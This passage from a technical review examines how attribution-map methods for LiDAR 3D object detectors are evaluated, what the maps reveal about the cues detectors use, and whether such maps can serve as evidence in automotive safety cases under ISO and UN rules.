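An explanation can score well on the pointing game, energy share and VEA without containing any information about what the detector used. For example, a program can give every point inside the predicted box a score of 1 and every other point 0, without looking inside the detector or running it again. For a well-placed box, this map would be nearly perfect on all three metrics, far ahead of FFAM's 0.664 for energy share and 0.391 for VEA.

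High localisation is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Low localisation is ambiguous too, as with the XC scores. The pointing game can still catch gross failures. When Grad-CAM's top point misses the car more than 90% of the time, its maps almost certainly don't explain the car detections.

The box map might also do well on deletion. It ranks all the car's points first, as the best order does in the simplified case above, where the order among those points makes no difference. A real detector relies on some points more than others, so a faithful map should beat the box map, but the published figures don't show whether FFAM does. Schinagl and colleagues compared OccAM with a random order of the points within the box, which is equivalent to the box map. Running the same test on FFAM would show how much its maps add beyond the box.

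The choice of settings can also depend on which kind of measure the researchers prefer. Liu and colleagues chose 64 concepts for FFAM, which gave the best localisation but slightly worse deletion and insertion scores than the other numbers tried. The two kinds of measure also diverge when FFAM takes its features from different blocks of the network. From the first block to the fourth, VEA rises from 0.084 to 0.208, while insertion falls from 0.911 to 0.905. That fall is tiny, but there is no sign that maps that cover the object better also rank the evidence better.

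### Scans that no sensor would record

Deletion and insertion tests run the detector on scans unlike any in its training data. Early in an insertion test, the scan has a few points from a car's corner in otherwise empty space. Halfway through a deletion test, a car may have lost its corners and number plate but kept its doors. In a real scan, a van parked in front of the car would hide one continuous part of it and add points of its own. If the detector misses the car in a test scan, the missing points may have been important, or the detector may handle unfamiliar patterns badly.

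Li and colleagues tested explanations for DGCNN, a classifier of CAD shapes, by removing the 500 highest-scoring of 1,024 points and measuring its accuracy. Accuracy fell to 45.2% with the ranking from LIME3D, Tan and Kotthaus's surrogate-model method, and to 63.7% with the best version of Li and colleagues' own method, InfoCons. It was 79.9% with a version of Zheng and colleagues' method that recalculates the scores after every ten points removed. By the usual standard, under which a larger drop means a more faithful explanation, LIME3D is the most faithful of the three. But Li and colleagues warn that a large drop may come from removing points in places that make the shape unrealistic. They had an interest in raising this objection because their method came second, but it applies equally to their own result.

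The Lamarr Institute's *An Explainability Method for Point Clouds* points out that deleting points from a scan, unlike deleting pixels from an image, doesn't require choosing a replacement such as black or an average colour. This removes one source of error, but the remaining scan can still be unrealistic.

A control could separate the effect of losing the highly ranked points from the effect of making the scan unusual. For every group of points that the attribution map ranks highly, an engineer could remove an equally large group of the same shape from elsewhere on the car in a second copy of the scan. Both scans would be about equally unusual, so if the detector still found the car in only one of them, the difference would have to come from which points were removed.

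In tests on a detector that uses both LiDAR and cameras, Beemelmanns and colleagues removed LiDAR cells and camera pixels together, so a good camera map could make up for a poor LiDAR map. Empty LiDAR cells can also inflate results when the least important regions are removed first. Removing an empty cell has no effect, so the detection score stays high at first for any map that ranks empty cells as least important, even if it ranks the filled cells badly.

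### Which objects and whose settings

Liu and colleagues tested the maps only on well-detected objects, with an IoU above 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. This leaves out false positives, which are among the cases where engineers most need an explanation. A hedge mistaken for a pedestrian has no annotated box, so none of the three localisation measures applies to it. Deletion would still work if it used the detector's original box as the reference. Schinagl and colleagues do this in their point-dropping test, but they don't report separate results for false positives. It is unknown whether maps of mistakes are as faithful as maps of correct detections.

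The only broad comparison of methods on LiDAR detectors comes from the paper that introduced FFAM, the method that scored best. The paper used OccAM's official settings but chose FFAM's layer, number of concepts and smoothing range by comparing scores on the same measures used in the comparison.

Tuning the number of concepts can't explain most of FFAM's lead. On KITTI, FFAM's deletion score, where lower is better, is about half of ODAM's with every number tried. Its lead over ODAM in energy share is less secure, because ODAM scores 0.633 and FFAM scores 0.664 with 64 concepts but only 0.639 to 0.647 with the other numbers. FFAM also led on Waymo, with a different detector.

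OccAM's poor results on Waymo are harder to interpret. Its masking varies with distance along a curve that the user has to fit to each dataset, and Liu and colleagues don't mention doing so. If they used the KITTI curve, many masks may have removed too much or too little, and the deletion score of 0.562 would be partly due to the wrong setting. Trying a few values of the overall masking rate would show how much of the gap comes from that setting.

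### Randomising the weights

A different kind of test changes the detector instead of the scan. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes replacing a network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. If the map stays much the same, it can't be showing what the network learned. The paper gives the example of the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient explanation, $(w_1, w_2)$, changes when the weights change.

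Researchers can run the weight-randomisation test by randomising all the weights at once, randomising the layers cumulatively, or randomising one layer and leaving the others unchanged. After each randomisation, they make a new attribution map and compare it with the original. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, measures the rank correlation between the two maps for an image classifier. A related test trains a second network on shuffled labels and checks whether its maps differ from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

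In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four gradient methods by randomising the weights of three image detectors. They graded how the maps changed on 15 images, giving higher grades to methods that responded more to the weights. All four methods got 7 for EfficientDet-D0 and 5 for SSD. For Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Integrated Gradients got 5, but the two versions of guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients during the backward pass, got 1. The guided backpropagation maps showed a checkerboard pattern when the weights were random.

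Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. Their evidence is fifteen images and grades assigned by eye, which is weak support for a general rule. But their advice to retest a method with each new detector, even if it passed with an earlier one, is sound.

The closest published case to a LiDAR detector appears to be the camera-only 3D detector that Beemelmanns and colleagues studied in 2023. When they randomised all its weights, the attention maps looked meaningless, and they concluded that the method had passed the test. When they kept the trained image network and randomised only the transformer decoder, the maps were very noisy but still highlighted parts of some relevant objects. Some of what an attention map shows may therefore come from the image features and not from how the decoder uses them. The team judged the maps by eye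 and did not measure how similar they were.

Neither Schinagl and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a weight-randomisation test, and there appears to be no published test of this kind for any LiDAR detector. Such a test is needed because Li and colleagues found that one gradient method highlighted similar corners of CAD shapes for networks with very different designs.

The test needs some adapting for detectors, because a detector with random weights won't output a sensible box, whereas a randomized classifier still outputs a score for "dog". The engineer would have to choose in advance which output to explain, for example the score of the anchor that produced the parked car's box before the weights were randomized.

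OccAM would probably pass trivially, because a random detector would hardly ever reproduce the original box. The similarity would be near zero for every mask, and the map would be almost blank. The outcome is less certain for FFAM. The gradient of one anchor's output reaches only the voxels that the convolutions connect to it and is usually strongest close to the anchor, so even an untrained network might give a map centred on the car. If it did, some of FFAM's 99% in the pointing game would come from the network's layout rather than from anything it had learned.

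Passing the test wouldn't prove that a map is faithful, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. Researchers disagree about how much a failure means. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite Yona and colleagues, who argue that the result depends on the images used. In a revised version that combines several objects in one image, plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, although both had failed the original.

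### Tests with people

None of these measures shows whether a map helps an engineer find a fault. Schinagl and colleagues call their maps interpretable based on examples and averages, and Liu and colleagues do much the same. Neither group reports a user study, nor do Beemelmanns and colleagues for their in-car display.

Such a study would need a task with a known answer. Two groups of engineers could look at the same false detections, one group with real attribution maps and the other with maps that only colour the box. Each engineer would predict whether the detection disappears when the points of a nearby object, such as a lamppost, are removed from the scan, and running the detector on the edited scan would show whether the prediction was right. If the group with real maps predicted no better than the other, the maps would have little value for this kind of debugging, however good their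 deletion scores.

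## What the maps have shown about detectors

The pattern in a single attribution map may come from an unusual viewing angle or a stray reflection. Researchers therefore combine the maps of many objects to find out which parts of cars or pedestrians a detector generally depends on.

### Combining many maps into one

Schinagl and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both shift, turn and stretch every object until its box fills one standard box. A point $x$ on an object with centre $c$, heading $\theta$, length $l$, width $w$ and height $h$ moves to

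$$x' = \operatorname{diag}\left(\tfrac{1}{l}, \tfrac{1}{w}, \tfrac{1}{h}\right) R(-\theta)\,(x - c),$$

where $R(-\theta)$ is the rotation that undoes the heading and the diagonal matrix divides each coordinate by the matching dimension of the box. They then divide the result into voxels and average the scores of all the points in each one. Saliency-LiDAR, the gradient method from *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, instead adds up the scores in each cell of a grid seen from above.

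Averages and sums of attribution scores can rank the same parts of a car in opposite orders. Suppose that, over many cars, a patch of roof collects 10 points scoring 0.8 each and a patch of tailgate collects 300 points scoring 0.1 each. The roof has the higher average, but the tailgate has the higher sum (30 compared with 8). The average measures how much a typical point in a patch matters, while the sum also depends on how often the laser hits the patch.

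Stretching the boxes lines up their corners exactly, but the vehicle parts inside them only roughly. A van's windscreen sits farther forward than a saloon's, so high scores on the windscreen pillars blur in the average. Waymo's vehicle class also includes lorries, so Schinagl and colleagues grouped its vehicles by size before averaging.

A combined map can also show a complete car, even though every scan misses the car's far side. *Behind the Curtain* (2021) describes such scans as "technically 2.5D".

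### Pedestrians and cyclists

Maps from OccAM and FFAM both show that the head and shoulders matter most for detecting pedestrians. Schinagl and colleagues found this pattern with OccAM in PointPillars, SECOND, PV-RCNN and Part-A2. Liu and colleagues found it with FFAM in SECOND and PV-RCNN on KITTI, and in CenterPoint and the newer DCDet on Waymo.

The emphasis on pedestrians' heads and shoulders is the best-supported pattern in the literature. OccAM deletes points and FFAM uses features and gradients from inside the network, so a flaw in one method is unlikely to produce the same error in the other. Averaging the maps could hide the importance of the legs, because their position differs in every scan, but OccAM's maps of individual pedestrians also consistently highlighted the head and shoulders. However, both teams judged the patterns by eye and didn't report what share of the score each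 part of the body received.

For cyclists, OccAM highlighted the head and shoulders and the reflectors on the bicycle, and FFAM highlighted the head and back. In the OccAM maps, the voxel-based detectors relied more on the head than PointPillars did.

These maps show where the important points are, but not which of their properties the detector used. *Efficient LiDAR Reflectance Compression via Scanning Serialization* (Zhu, You and colleagues, 2025) tested three trained detectors on KITTI with and without the points' intensity. One of them, PointRCNN, works directly on points instead of voxels. The table gives average precision in percent at KITTI's moderate difficulty, first with intensity and then without.

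| | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 78.4 → 74.2 | 51.4 → 14.1 | 62.8 → 34.3 |
| SECOND | 81.6 → 78.9 | 51.2 → 35.7 | 66.7 → 50.6 |
| PointRCNN | 80.5 → 77.0 | 55.0 → 35.3 | 70.9 → 42.5 |

PointPillars lost almost three-quarters of its precision for pedestrians, which an engineer could not have guessed from a map showing that the head and shoulders mattered most. Schinagl and colleagues also trained PointPillars without intensity, and the head and shoulders were still the most important area. Two detectors can therefore have similar maps but use different properties of the points.

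Zhu and colleagues didn't retrain the networks, so part of the drop in precision may come from giving them unfamiliar input. The drop therefore doesn't prove that a detector needs intensity to find pedestrians.

### Number plates, pillars and roofs

Schinagl and colleagues found that a car's roof was important in every detector they compared, while its doors mattered little. Number plates, which reflect the laser strongly, were especially important in PointPillars, less so in PV-RCNN, and least in SECOND.

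When the team trained PointPillars without intensity, the maps' emphasis moved from the plates to the edges of the car, much as in SECOND. This is stronger evidence than the maps alone because the experiment removed the suspected cause, intensity. If the detector had relied on a plate's shape or position, removing intensity should have made little difference. However, two networks trained on the same data can also differ by chance, so the team should have trained a second PointPillars model with intensity to see how much its map changed.

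The results of Zhu and colleagues fit this pattern. When they removed the intensity of every point, PointPillars lost 4.2 percentage points of precision for cars and SECOND lost 2.7. But the removal wasn't limited to the plates, so the results don't show how much of the loss came from them.

The windscreen pillars stand out in a scan because most of the laser light passes through the glass on either side. They mattered little in PointPillars, more in SECOND and most in PV-RCNN. Schinagl and colleagues attribute this to how finely each detector divides the scene. That is plausible, since PointPillars merges all the points above each 16 cm square of ground, but the three detectors differ in many other ways.

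*GACE* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2023) reports that SECOND is more precise on Waymo for vehicles seen from behind, and offers the finding about reflective plates as a possible explanation. The OccAM maps give only weak support for this, because plates were less important in SECOND than in PointPillars on KITTI, and their importance varied on Waymo. A direct test would be to give the plate points the same intensity as the bodywork around them and run SECOND again.

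### Three accounts of SECOND

All three methods have produced maps of cars for SECOND on KITTI.

| | OccAM | FFAM | Saliency-LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important areas | Roof, windscreen pillars and edges | Four corners, but the top for height | L-shape along the edges |
| Output explained | How well the whole detection survives | The box and confidence together, or one attribute | The predictions that best overlap the object |
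| Height in the map | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distance of the cars | No stated limit | No stated limit | 5 to 8 m |
| Combination | Average | Average | Sum |

The corners and the L-shape are compatible, because an L along two sides of a car includes three of its corners, and FFAM's average over cars seen from different directions can fill in the fourth. OccAM also reports the edges for SECOND.

The L-shape may come partly from the data. In *An Efficient L-Shape Fitting Method for Vehicle Pose Detection with 2D LiDAR* (2018), most vehicles within range of a LiDAR mounted near the ground appeared as an L, because the sensor scanned two sides at once. Saliency-LiDAR adds up scores, so the sides with the most points tend to get higher totals.

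The same effect could explain why its PointPillars maps highlighted the left corner. In right-hand traffic, cars parked on the right and oncoming cars both have their left side facing the sensor. If "left" means the car's own left, the highlighting may reflect the traffic more than the detector. The nuScenes dataset could be used to check this because it includes drives in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. If traffic is the cause, separate maps for the two cities should highlight opposite sides.

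The results for the roof are harder to reconcile. OccAM scores it highly, but seen from above it covers the middle of the car, where Saliency-LiDAR found low and sometimes negative scores. One reason may be that the roof has very few points. A few important points can give it a high average in OccAM but only a low sum in Saliency-LiDAR. KITTI's LiDAR sits 1.73 m above the road, 23 cm higher than the roof of a car 1.5 m tall. A flat roof 2 m long that starts 6 m away spans about 0.5 degrees vertically, enough for one or two beams. At 20 m it spans 0.06 degrees and usually gets none, so most roof points probably lie on rails and curved edges.

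A likely reason OccAM and FFAM disagree is that they measure different things. OccAM tests whether a detection survives heavy masking, whereas FFAM takes gradients on the full scan. A roof edge may be enough to find a car in a heavily masked scan, while small changes at the corners have more effect on the exact box when all the points are present. How the scores are combined can't explain the disagreement, because both methods average them in the same way.

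The parts of a car that a detector relies on also depend on the attribute being explained. In the OccAM supplement, Schinagl and colleagues found that PointPillars relied mainly on the roof for a car's heading, and that the windscreen pillars mattered more for its size. Liu and colleagues found that SECOND relied on the corners for heading, length and width. These results differ even for the same attribute, but they come from different detectors as well as different methods. An OccAM map of heading for SECOND would show whether the method causes the difference.

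The two methods' results are more similar on Waymo. OccAM again highlighted the roof and windscreen pillars in SECOND, and FFAM highlighted the front, back and windscreen pillars in CenterPoint and DCDet. Liu and colleagues changed both the detector and the dataset, so it's unclear which change moved the emphasis away from the corners. A claim that SECOND "uses the corners" should therefore specify the attribute, dataset and method.

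### Cars detected from the space around them

PointPillars still detected some cars after Schinagl and colleagues removed all the points inside the cars' bounding boxes, apparently by using the gaps in the ground points. This contradicts the claim in *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) that object detectors ignore such gaps and learn only from points on objects.

The experiment with emptied boxes doesn't show that PointPillars can find objects the LiDAR missed. According to *Far3Det* (2022), 15.6% of the labelled objects in nuScenes have no LiDAR points because they are hidden or too far away. A hidden car lies in the gap behind another object, and a distant one may have hardly any ground points around it to outline a gap. Removing a car's points in an experiment leaves a gap with a much clearer outline.

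The same sensitivity could cause false detections. A puddle that reflects the laser away from the sensor may leave a hole in the ground points, and an engineer could test whether the detector mistakes some of these holes for cars.

In *Can We Remove the Ground?*, Zeng, Presta and colleagues (2024) tested which ground points the detector PVT-SSD needed on KITTI, so that vehicles could send each other smaller point clouds. Their results provide evidence about the role of an object's surroundings that doesn't depend on attribution maps. Removing all the ground points outside the labelled boxes lowered the detector's accuracy for cars by more than 3%. Keeping the ground points inside boxes enlarged by 30% restored the accuracy. For a car 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide, this enlargement adds about 60 cm at each end and 24 cm on each side.

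This suggests that the ground right beside a car helps, although most detections don't depend on it. But the test kept ground only around labelled objects, so the remaining patches could have revealed the objects' locations to the detector. Zeng and colleagues also built a filter that doesn't use labels. It deletes flat, low areas and then restores those near anything that remains. At equal file sizes, the filter lowered precision for cars by an average of 1.89 percentage points without the second step and 0.14 with it, compared with keeping all the ground. Some of this improvement may come from restoring points on the cars themselves, because the first step had also deleted about 2% of those.

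### What false positives look like

Schinagl and colleagues describe two objects that PointPillars mistook for cars. On a dumpster, the map highlighted the top rear edge, which they think the detector confused with roof rails. On a trailer, the map highlighted the number plate.

Both explanations are plausible, and the second fits with how much plates matter to this detector. But the team didn't report whether changing the highlighted points removed the false detections. An engineer could test this by lowering the intensity of the trailer's plate, or deleting the dumpster's top edge, and running the detector again.

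Liu and colleagues compared the average attribution maps for SECOND's true and false positives and found similar patterns in both. They concluded that the detector outputs a false positive because it finds a pattern like that of a real object. The false positives had about a third of the point density of the true positives and more stray points around them. They suggest that both differences may be important causes of the false detections.

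The definition of a false positive weakens this conclusion. KITTI's IoU threshold for cars is strict, so the false positives probably include real cars with slightly misplaced boxes, whose maps would look like those of true positives. Distance could also explain the lower density, because a car at 35 m returns about a third as many points as the same car at 20 m. The comparison would be much more informative if it separated boxes that overlap a real object from boxes that overlap nothing.

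The ratio of cars to pedestrians to cyclists is 36:5:2 among true positives and 13:8:2 among false positives, so pedestrians have about 4.4 times as many false positives per true positive as cars do.

The similar average maps can be consistent with the finding by Gu and colleagues that true positives in PointPillars usually had a larger share of their attribution inside the box than false positives did. If the scores outside the box fall in a different place for every false positive, averaging spreads them out, and only the pattern common to the boxes remains visible. An average map can therefore hide the difference that would help an engineer recognise a false positive.

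### Removing the regions that matter most

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* tests whether the regions that rank highest in a class map matter to the detector. On KITTI, disturbing or removing these regions lowered PointPillars' recall (the share of real objects it finds) faster than doing the same to random regions. On nuScenes, the highly ranked regions had a larger effect than the central part of the object. Recall also fell for SECOND.

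This evidence is causal, because the experiment changed the input and measured the effect on the detections. It shows that the maps can identify areas the detectors need, which high scores on a map can't show by themselves. But the evidence applies to cars or pedestrians as a class, not to the map of any one detection.

The test also doesn't fully separate a region's importance from its number of points. It compared equal numbers of regions, but Saliency-LiDAR's summed scores favour regions with many points, so removing those regions may have removed more of the object. A fairer comparison would remove equal numbers of points from the object in both cases.

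Removing regions with negative scores also made detection worse, although less than removing those with positive scores. This suggests caution about the details of the maps, because removing these regions should have helped if their negative scores meant that they counted against the detection.

The map made from PointPillars also predicted which regions mattered to SECOND at least as well as SECOND's own map did. The paper presents this as evidence that the two detectors share weaknesses, but it could also mean that the maps mainly show where cars have the most points. Either way, the difference between PointPillars' left corner and SECOND's L-shape may be weak evidence of how the two detectors work.

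## Using attribution maps in a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole vehicle, such as "this car can drive itself in Phoenix without unreasonable risk". Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of new UN rules, explains that regulators chose this kind of structured argument over a single pass mark.

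For pedestrian detection, the smaller claims might be that the test data represent the streets of Phoenix, that the detector finds nearly all the pedestrians in those data, and that it will do about as well on untested streets. Statistics can support the second claim. If the detector finds all of 3,000 independently sampled pedestrians, its miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because $(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$. Lowering this limit to 1 in a million would take about three million pedestrians without a miss. Both limits apply only to streets like those in the test.

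Attribution maps might help in judging whether a detector's test results will hold on untested streets. A detector that recognises pedestrians by their bodies should work better on a new street than one that relies on the crossing signs beside them, even if both have the same test score.

### What standards and law ask for

ISO 21448:2022 covers hazards that arise without a fault, whereas safety engineers traditionally looked for faults such as a broken wire or a software bug. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian under an umbrella while working as its designers intended. In the standard's terms, the detector has a functional insufficiency and the umbrella is a triggering condition. The standard requires developers to search for triggering conditions and reduce the risk from them, but not to explain individual detections. Beemelmanns and colleagues point out that neither ISO 21448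 nor ISO 26262, which deals with faults in vehicle electronics, was designed for black-box systems.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses AI in series-production vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. According to ISO's summary, it doesn't cover specific methods such as deep neural networks in detail. Its published scope neither rules out nor requires attribution maps as evidence. It is still in its first edition, which ISO marked for revision in February 2026.

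UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case but largely leaves the choice of methods to the developer. AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. Its stages run from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and each produces part of the argument. Attribution maps would fit best in the verification stage, beside the test results, but AMLAS does not require them.

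The UN rules on automated driving come in two versions. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries that write its contents into their own law, such as the United States, and Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the rules and gave an earlier estimate, that they would probably take effect in about a month.

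NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lists the main parts of the draft global version in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). They include driving performance, a safety management system, testing, a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment, but not explanations of what the perception system detects. The accompanying draft guidance is due for adoption in March 2027. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, one proposed passage would let manufacturers combine several approaches to show that a system is as safe as a competent and careful driver. Authorities would not presume any of these approaches to be better than the others.

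A separate UN group is working on AI itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal to set up the group, approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* lists the group's reference document as unfinished, with a requested new deadline of June 2027. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through manufacturers' organisational processes, such as data management and change control, rather than through technical requirements. That approach would probably leave explanation methods optional.

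The EU's AI Act classifies certain vehicle components as high-risk, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that the EU regulates them mainly through vehicle type approval. Under the Act's 2024 text, its detailed duties on transparency and human oversight don't apply directly to vehicles, and lawmakers only have to take them into account when writing future vehicle rules. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which Taylor Wessing expected to change little for vehicles. The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles already require a safety management system and an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept. Inside Global Tech, in *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its type-approval framework.

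A manufacturer who puts attribution maps in a safety case therefore does so by choice, and has to show what they add.

### Uses from training to accident investigation

During development, engineers can use attribution maps to look for spurious cues, which accompany an object in the training data but not everywhere on the road. To support a claim in the safety case that the detector doesn't depend on a suspected cue, engineers need to remove the cue, count the lost detections and repeat the test after any retraining.

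The closest published example for LiDAR is Schinagl and colleagues' finding that PointPillars relies on number plates. The KITTI cars were recorded in Karlsruhe, where cars have reflective plates at both ends, whereas Arizona requires only a rear plate. If the detector needs the front plate, the training data has a gap, and an engineer can add cars without one. No one appears to have published this fix for a LiDAR detector or shown that it reduces the number of missed cars.

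Attribution maps are less useful for finding cues that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers that relied on planted cues. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective at detecting a cue the user didn't already know about. The attribution methods among them also sometimes indicated a cue that the classifier didn't use.

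Before release, a developer following ISO 21448 wants to claim that its search has found the main triggering conditions. Attribution maps of false detections can suggest candidates, such as the trailer's number plate or the gaps in the ground points that OccAM highlighted for PointPillars. To confirm a candidate, the developer has to compare error rates with and without it. If the detector outputs a phantom car in 6 of 200 sweeps with a large puddle and in 1 of 2,000 without one, the rate is 60 times higher with puddles. No published LiDAR study appears to measure both rates for a condition found with an attribution map.

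Maps could also support the claim that an updated detector still relies on the same evidence as the old one. This matters because, according to a paper on AI in vehicle safety systems summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, every retrained model is a new version that must be validated again. Engineers would compare maps of the same objects from both versions. They would also need maps from two training runs of the same version, to see how much difference to expect by chance. The published comparisons of maps from different LiDAR detectors don't report this chance difference.

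Ordinary test scores may reveal a problem sooner than an attribution map. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a way to make detectors more robust to corrupted scans. On corrupted KITTI data, the method raised SECOND's average precision from 62.2 to 67.1 and PointRCNN's from 61.0 to 64.4. On ONCE, another driving dataset, it raised the scores for five of six combinations of detector and object class, but PointRCNN's score for pedestrians fell from 4.19 to 3.87. An attribution map might help explain that drop.

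For use while the car is driving, the safety case would claim that a monitor recognises unreliable detections in time to act. The evidence would be the share of wrong detections the monitor catches and the number of false alarms it raises, compared with using the class score alone. Gu and colleagues' XC did worse than the class score at sorting true from false positives. The attention maps in the Aachen research vehicle are fast enough, but Beemelmanns and colleagues don't report using them to trigger alarms. OccAM is far too slow. All three methods start from objects the detector has found, so none would raise an alarm about a missed pedestrian.

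After an accident, the manufacturer may want to claim that it has found the cause and fixed it. An attribution map can suggest a cause, which can be tested by rerunning the detector on the scan with the suspected points changed. The fix needs testing on many similar scenes, because a detector can learn to handle one recorded accident and still fail in a similar scene. No published accident investigation appears to have used a LiDAR attribution map.

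Such an investigation also depends on what the car recorded. The UN rules require a data storage system for safety-relevant data, but making an attribution map requires the raw scan and the exact version of the detector, not just a log of when the automated system was on. A sensor like KITTI's produces about 19 MB of raw scans per second, or 1.2 GB per minute, assuming 10 sweeps per second, 120,000 points per sweep, four values per point and four bytes per value.

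Accidents are harder to investigate with end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. In a paper for the UN working group in October 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns about reproducing these systems' behaviour and finding the root cause of accidents. A separate LiDAR detector at least produces a list of boxes, so investigators can check whether it detected the pedestrian.

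### Testing one claim

Suppose a safety case contains the claim "the pedestrian detector relies on the body, not on nearby objects". As evidence, an engineer makes attribution maps for 1,000 detected pedestrians and finds that, on average, 86.5% of the attribution lies on the body, mostly on the head and shoulders. This fits the published maps from OccAM and FFAM. There are several reasons, which safety engineers call defeaters, to doubt that this evidence supports the claim.

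The map may be unfaithful, so the engineer needs to show that the method's maps do better than colouring the whole box. The test needs to use pedestrians and this detector, because a method that works well for cars in SECOND may not work well here.

The average can also hide the cases that matter. If 950 of the maps have 90% of their attribution on the body and the other 50 have only 20%, the average is

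$$\frac{950 \times 90\% + 50 \times 20\%}{1000} = 86.5\%.$$

One pedestrian detection in twenty would then depend mostly on something other than the pedestrian, yet the average share would be only 3.5 percentage points lower than if none did. Combining the maps into a single picture makes these detections even harder to see. The engineer should report how many maps fall below a chosen share and inspect those individually.

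The scenes may not represent the streets where the car will drive. If only 20 of the 1,000 pedestrians were pushing a pram and all 20 had good maps, then at the 95% confidence level, up to 14% of people pushing prams could still have bad ones. The sample also contains only pedestrians the detector found, so it leaves out anyone the detector missed because of a nearby object.

Even a faithful map from representative scenes doesn't directly indicate how often a detector fails. A detector that relies entirely on the body could still miss one pedestrian in ten, while one that uses the ground around the feet could miss almost none. A map showing reliance on the body can also hide a weakness, such as dependence on the points' intensity. PointPillars' precision for pedestrians dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues removed intensity.

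The engineer can make the claim testable by defining "relies" through an experiment. For each of the 1,000 pedestrians, a program deletes the points of every other object within 2 m and runs the detector again. Suppose 12 detections (1.2%) disappear, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 2.1%. As a control, the program deletes equally large patches of background farther from the pedestrian. If nine detections disappear in the control, most of the 12 losses probably come from damage to the scan rather than the absence of the nearby objects.

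The safety case could then claim that, in scenes like these, removing nearby objects makes the detector lose at most about 2% of its pedestrian detections. The experiment supports this claim without any maps. Maps are still useful for choosing what to delete, for example if they show attribution on objects 4 m away that the 2 m limit would have left out.

### Explaining a pedestrian the detector missed

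A missed pedestrian is usually more dangerous than a false detection, but the detector outputs no box for an attribution map to explain. The engineer has to choose another output to explain, and the right choice depends on which stage of the detector lost the pedestrian.

The detector may have proposed a good box and then deleted it during non-maximum suppression. If two pedestrian boxes, each 80 cm by 60 cm, have centres 25 cm apart along their longer side, they share 55 cm of a combined length of 105 cm, so their IoU is 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, suppression deletes one of them. Two adults side by side are normally farther apart than this, but an adult and the child they are holding may not be.

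When non-maximum suppression deletes a box because it overlaps another, an attribution map of the deleted box will probably look normal, since the detector had enough evidence for it. The map doesn't cover the overlap rule that caused the deletion. An engineer can find such cases by listing the boxes before suppression, and can check the effect of a higher overlap threshold by rerunning suppression.

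Perhaps more often, no box near the pedestrian reached the confidence threshold. An anchor-based detector still calculates a score for every anchor, so the engineer can take the box from the annotator's label and explain the score of the anchor that fits it best. CenterPoint has no anchors, so the engineer can instead explain the heatmap value at the pedestrian's true centre. With a two-stage detector, the engineer also needs to check whether the first stage discarded the pedestrian before the second stage calculated a final score.

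Suppose the best anchor has a pedestrian score of 0.12 and the threshold is 0.3. Integrated Gradients with a baseline score of 0.01 divides the difference of 0.11 among the input features. This explains the little evidence the detector found, but the engineer wants to know why the score fell 0.18 short of the threshold. Features with negative attributions are possible reasons, but so are points the sensor never recorded, which can't receive attributions.

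A detector may miss a distant child only because too few LiDAR points land on the child. At 40 m, neighbouring pulses from KITTI's sensor land about 13 cm apart horizontally and 30 cm apart vertically, so a child 1.1 m tall and 35 cm wide gets about ten points. If a parked car hides the child's lower half, about five remain. The engineer can check how often the detector misses other children with equally few points. If it misses nearly all of them, the problem is probably the sensor's resolution or the training data, and an attribution map of five points won't add much.

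If the detector usually finds such children, something particular to the scene may have caused the miss. Suppose the map gives negative scores to a lamppost beside the child. The engineer deletes the lamppost's points, and the anchor's raw output rises from −2 to −0.5. After the sigmoid, the output goes from 0.12 to 0.38, so the detector now finds the child. Repeating the deletion for every missed pedestrian beside a post, with a control deletion elsewhere, would show what share of the misses is due to posts. This would link the explanation to a failure rate, which the map alone cannot do.

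OccAM can use the hand-placed box as its target. Reading the anchor's score in each masked scan, instead of looking for an overlapping box, avoids a map of zeros. However, this requires access to the detector's internals, which OccAM normally doesn't need.

A map for a hand-placed box also needs to be compared with maps for boxes at random places on the pavement. The detector scores every anchor, including those over empty road, so a map can be computed even where there is no pedestrian. If the maps for missed pedestrians look much like the maps for random places, they do little to explain why the detector missed those pedestrians.

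No published study seems to have tested explanations on a large sample of objects missed by a LiDAR detector. Li and colleagues explained one missed car in a KITTI scene, and Kuroki and Yamasaki's example of a missed person comes from photographs rather than LiDAR data.

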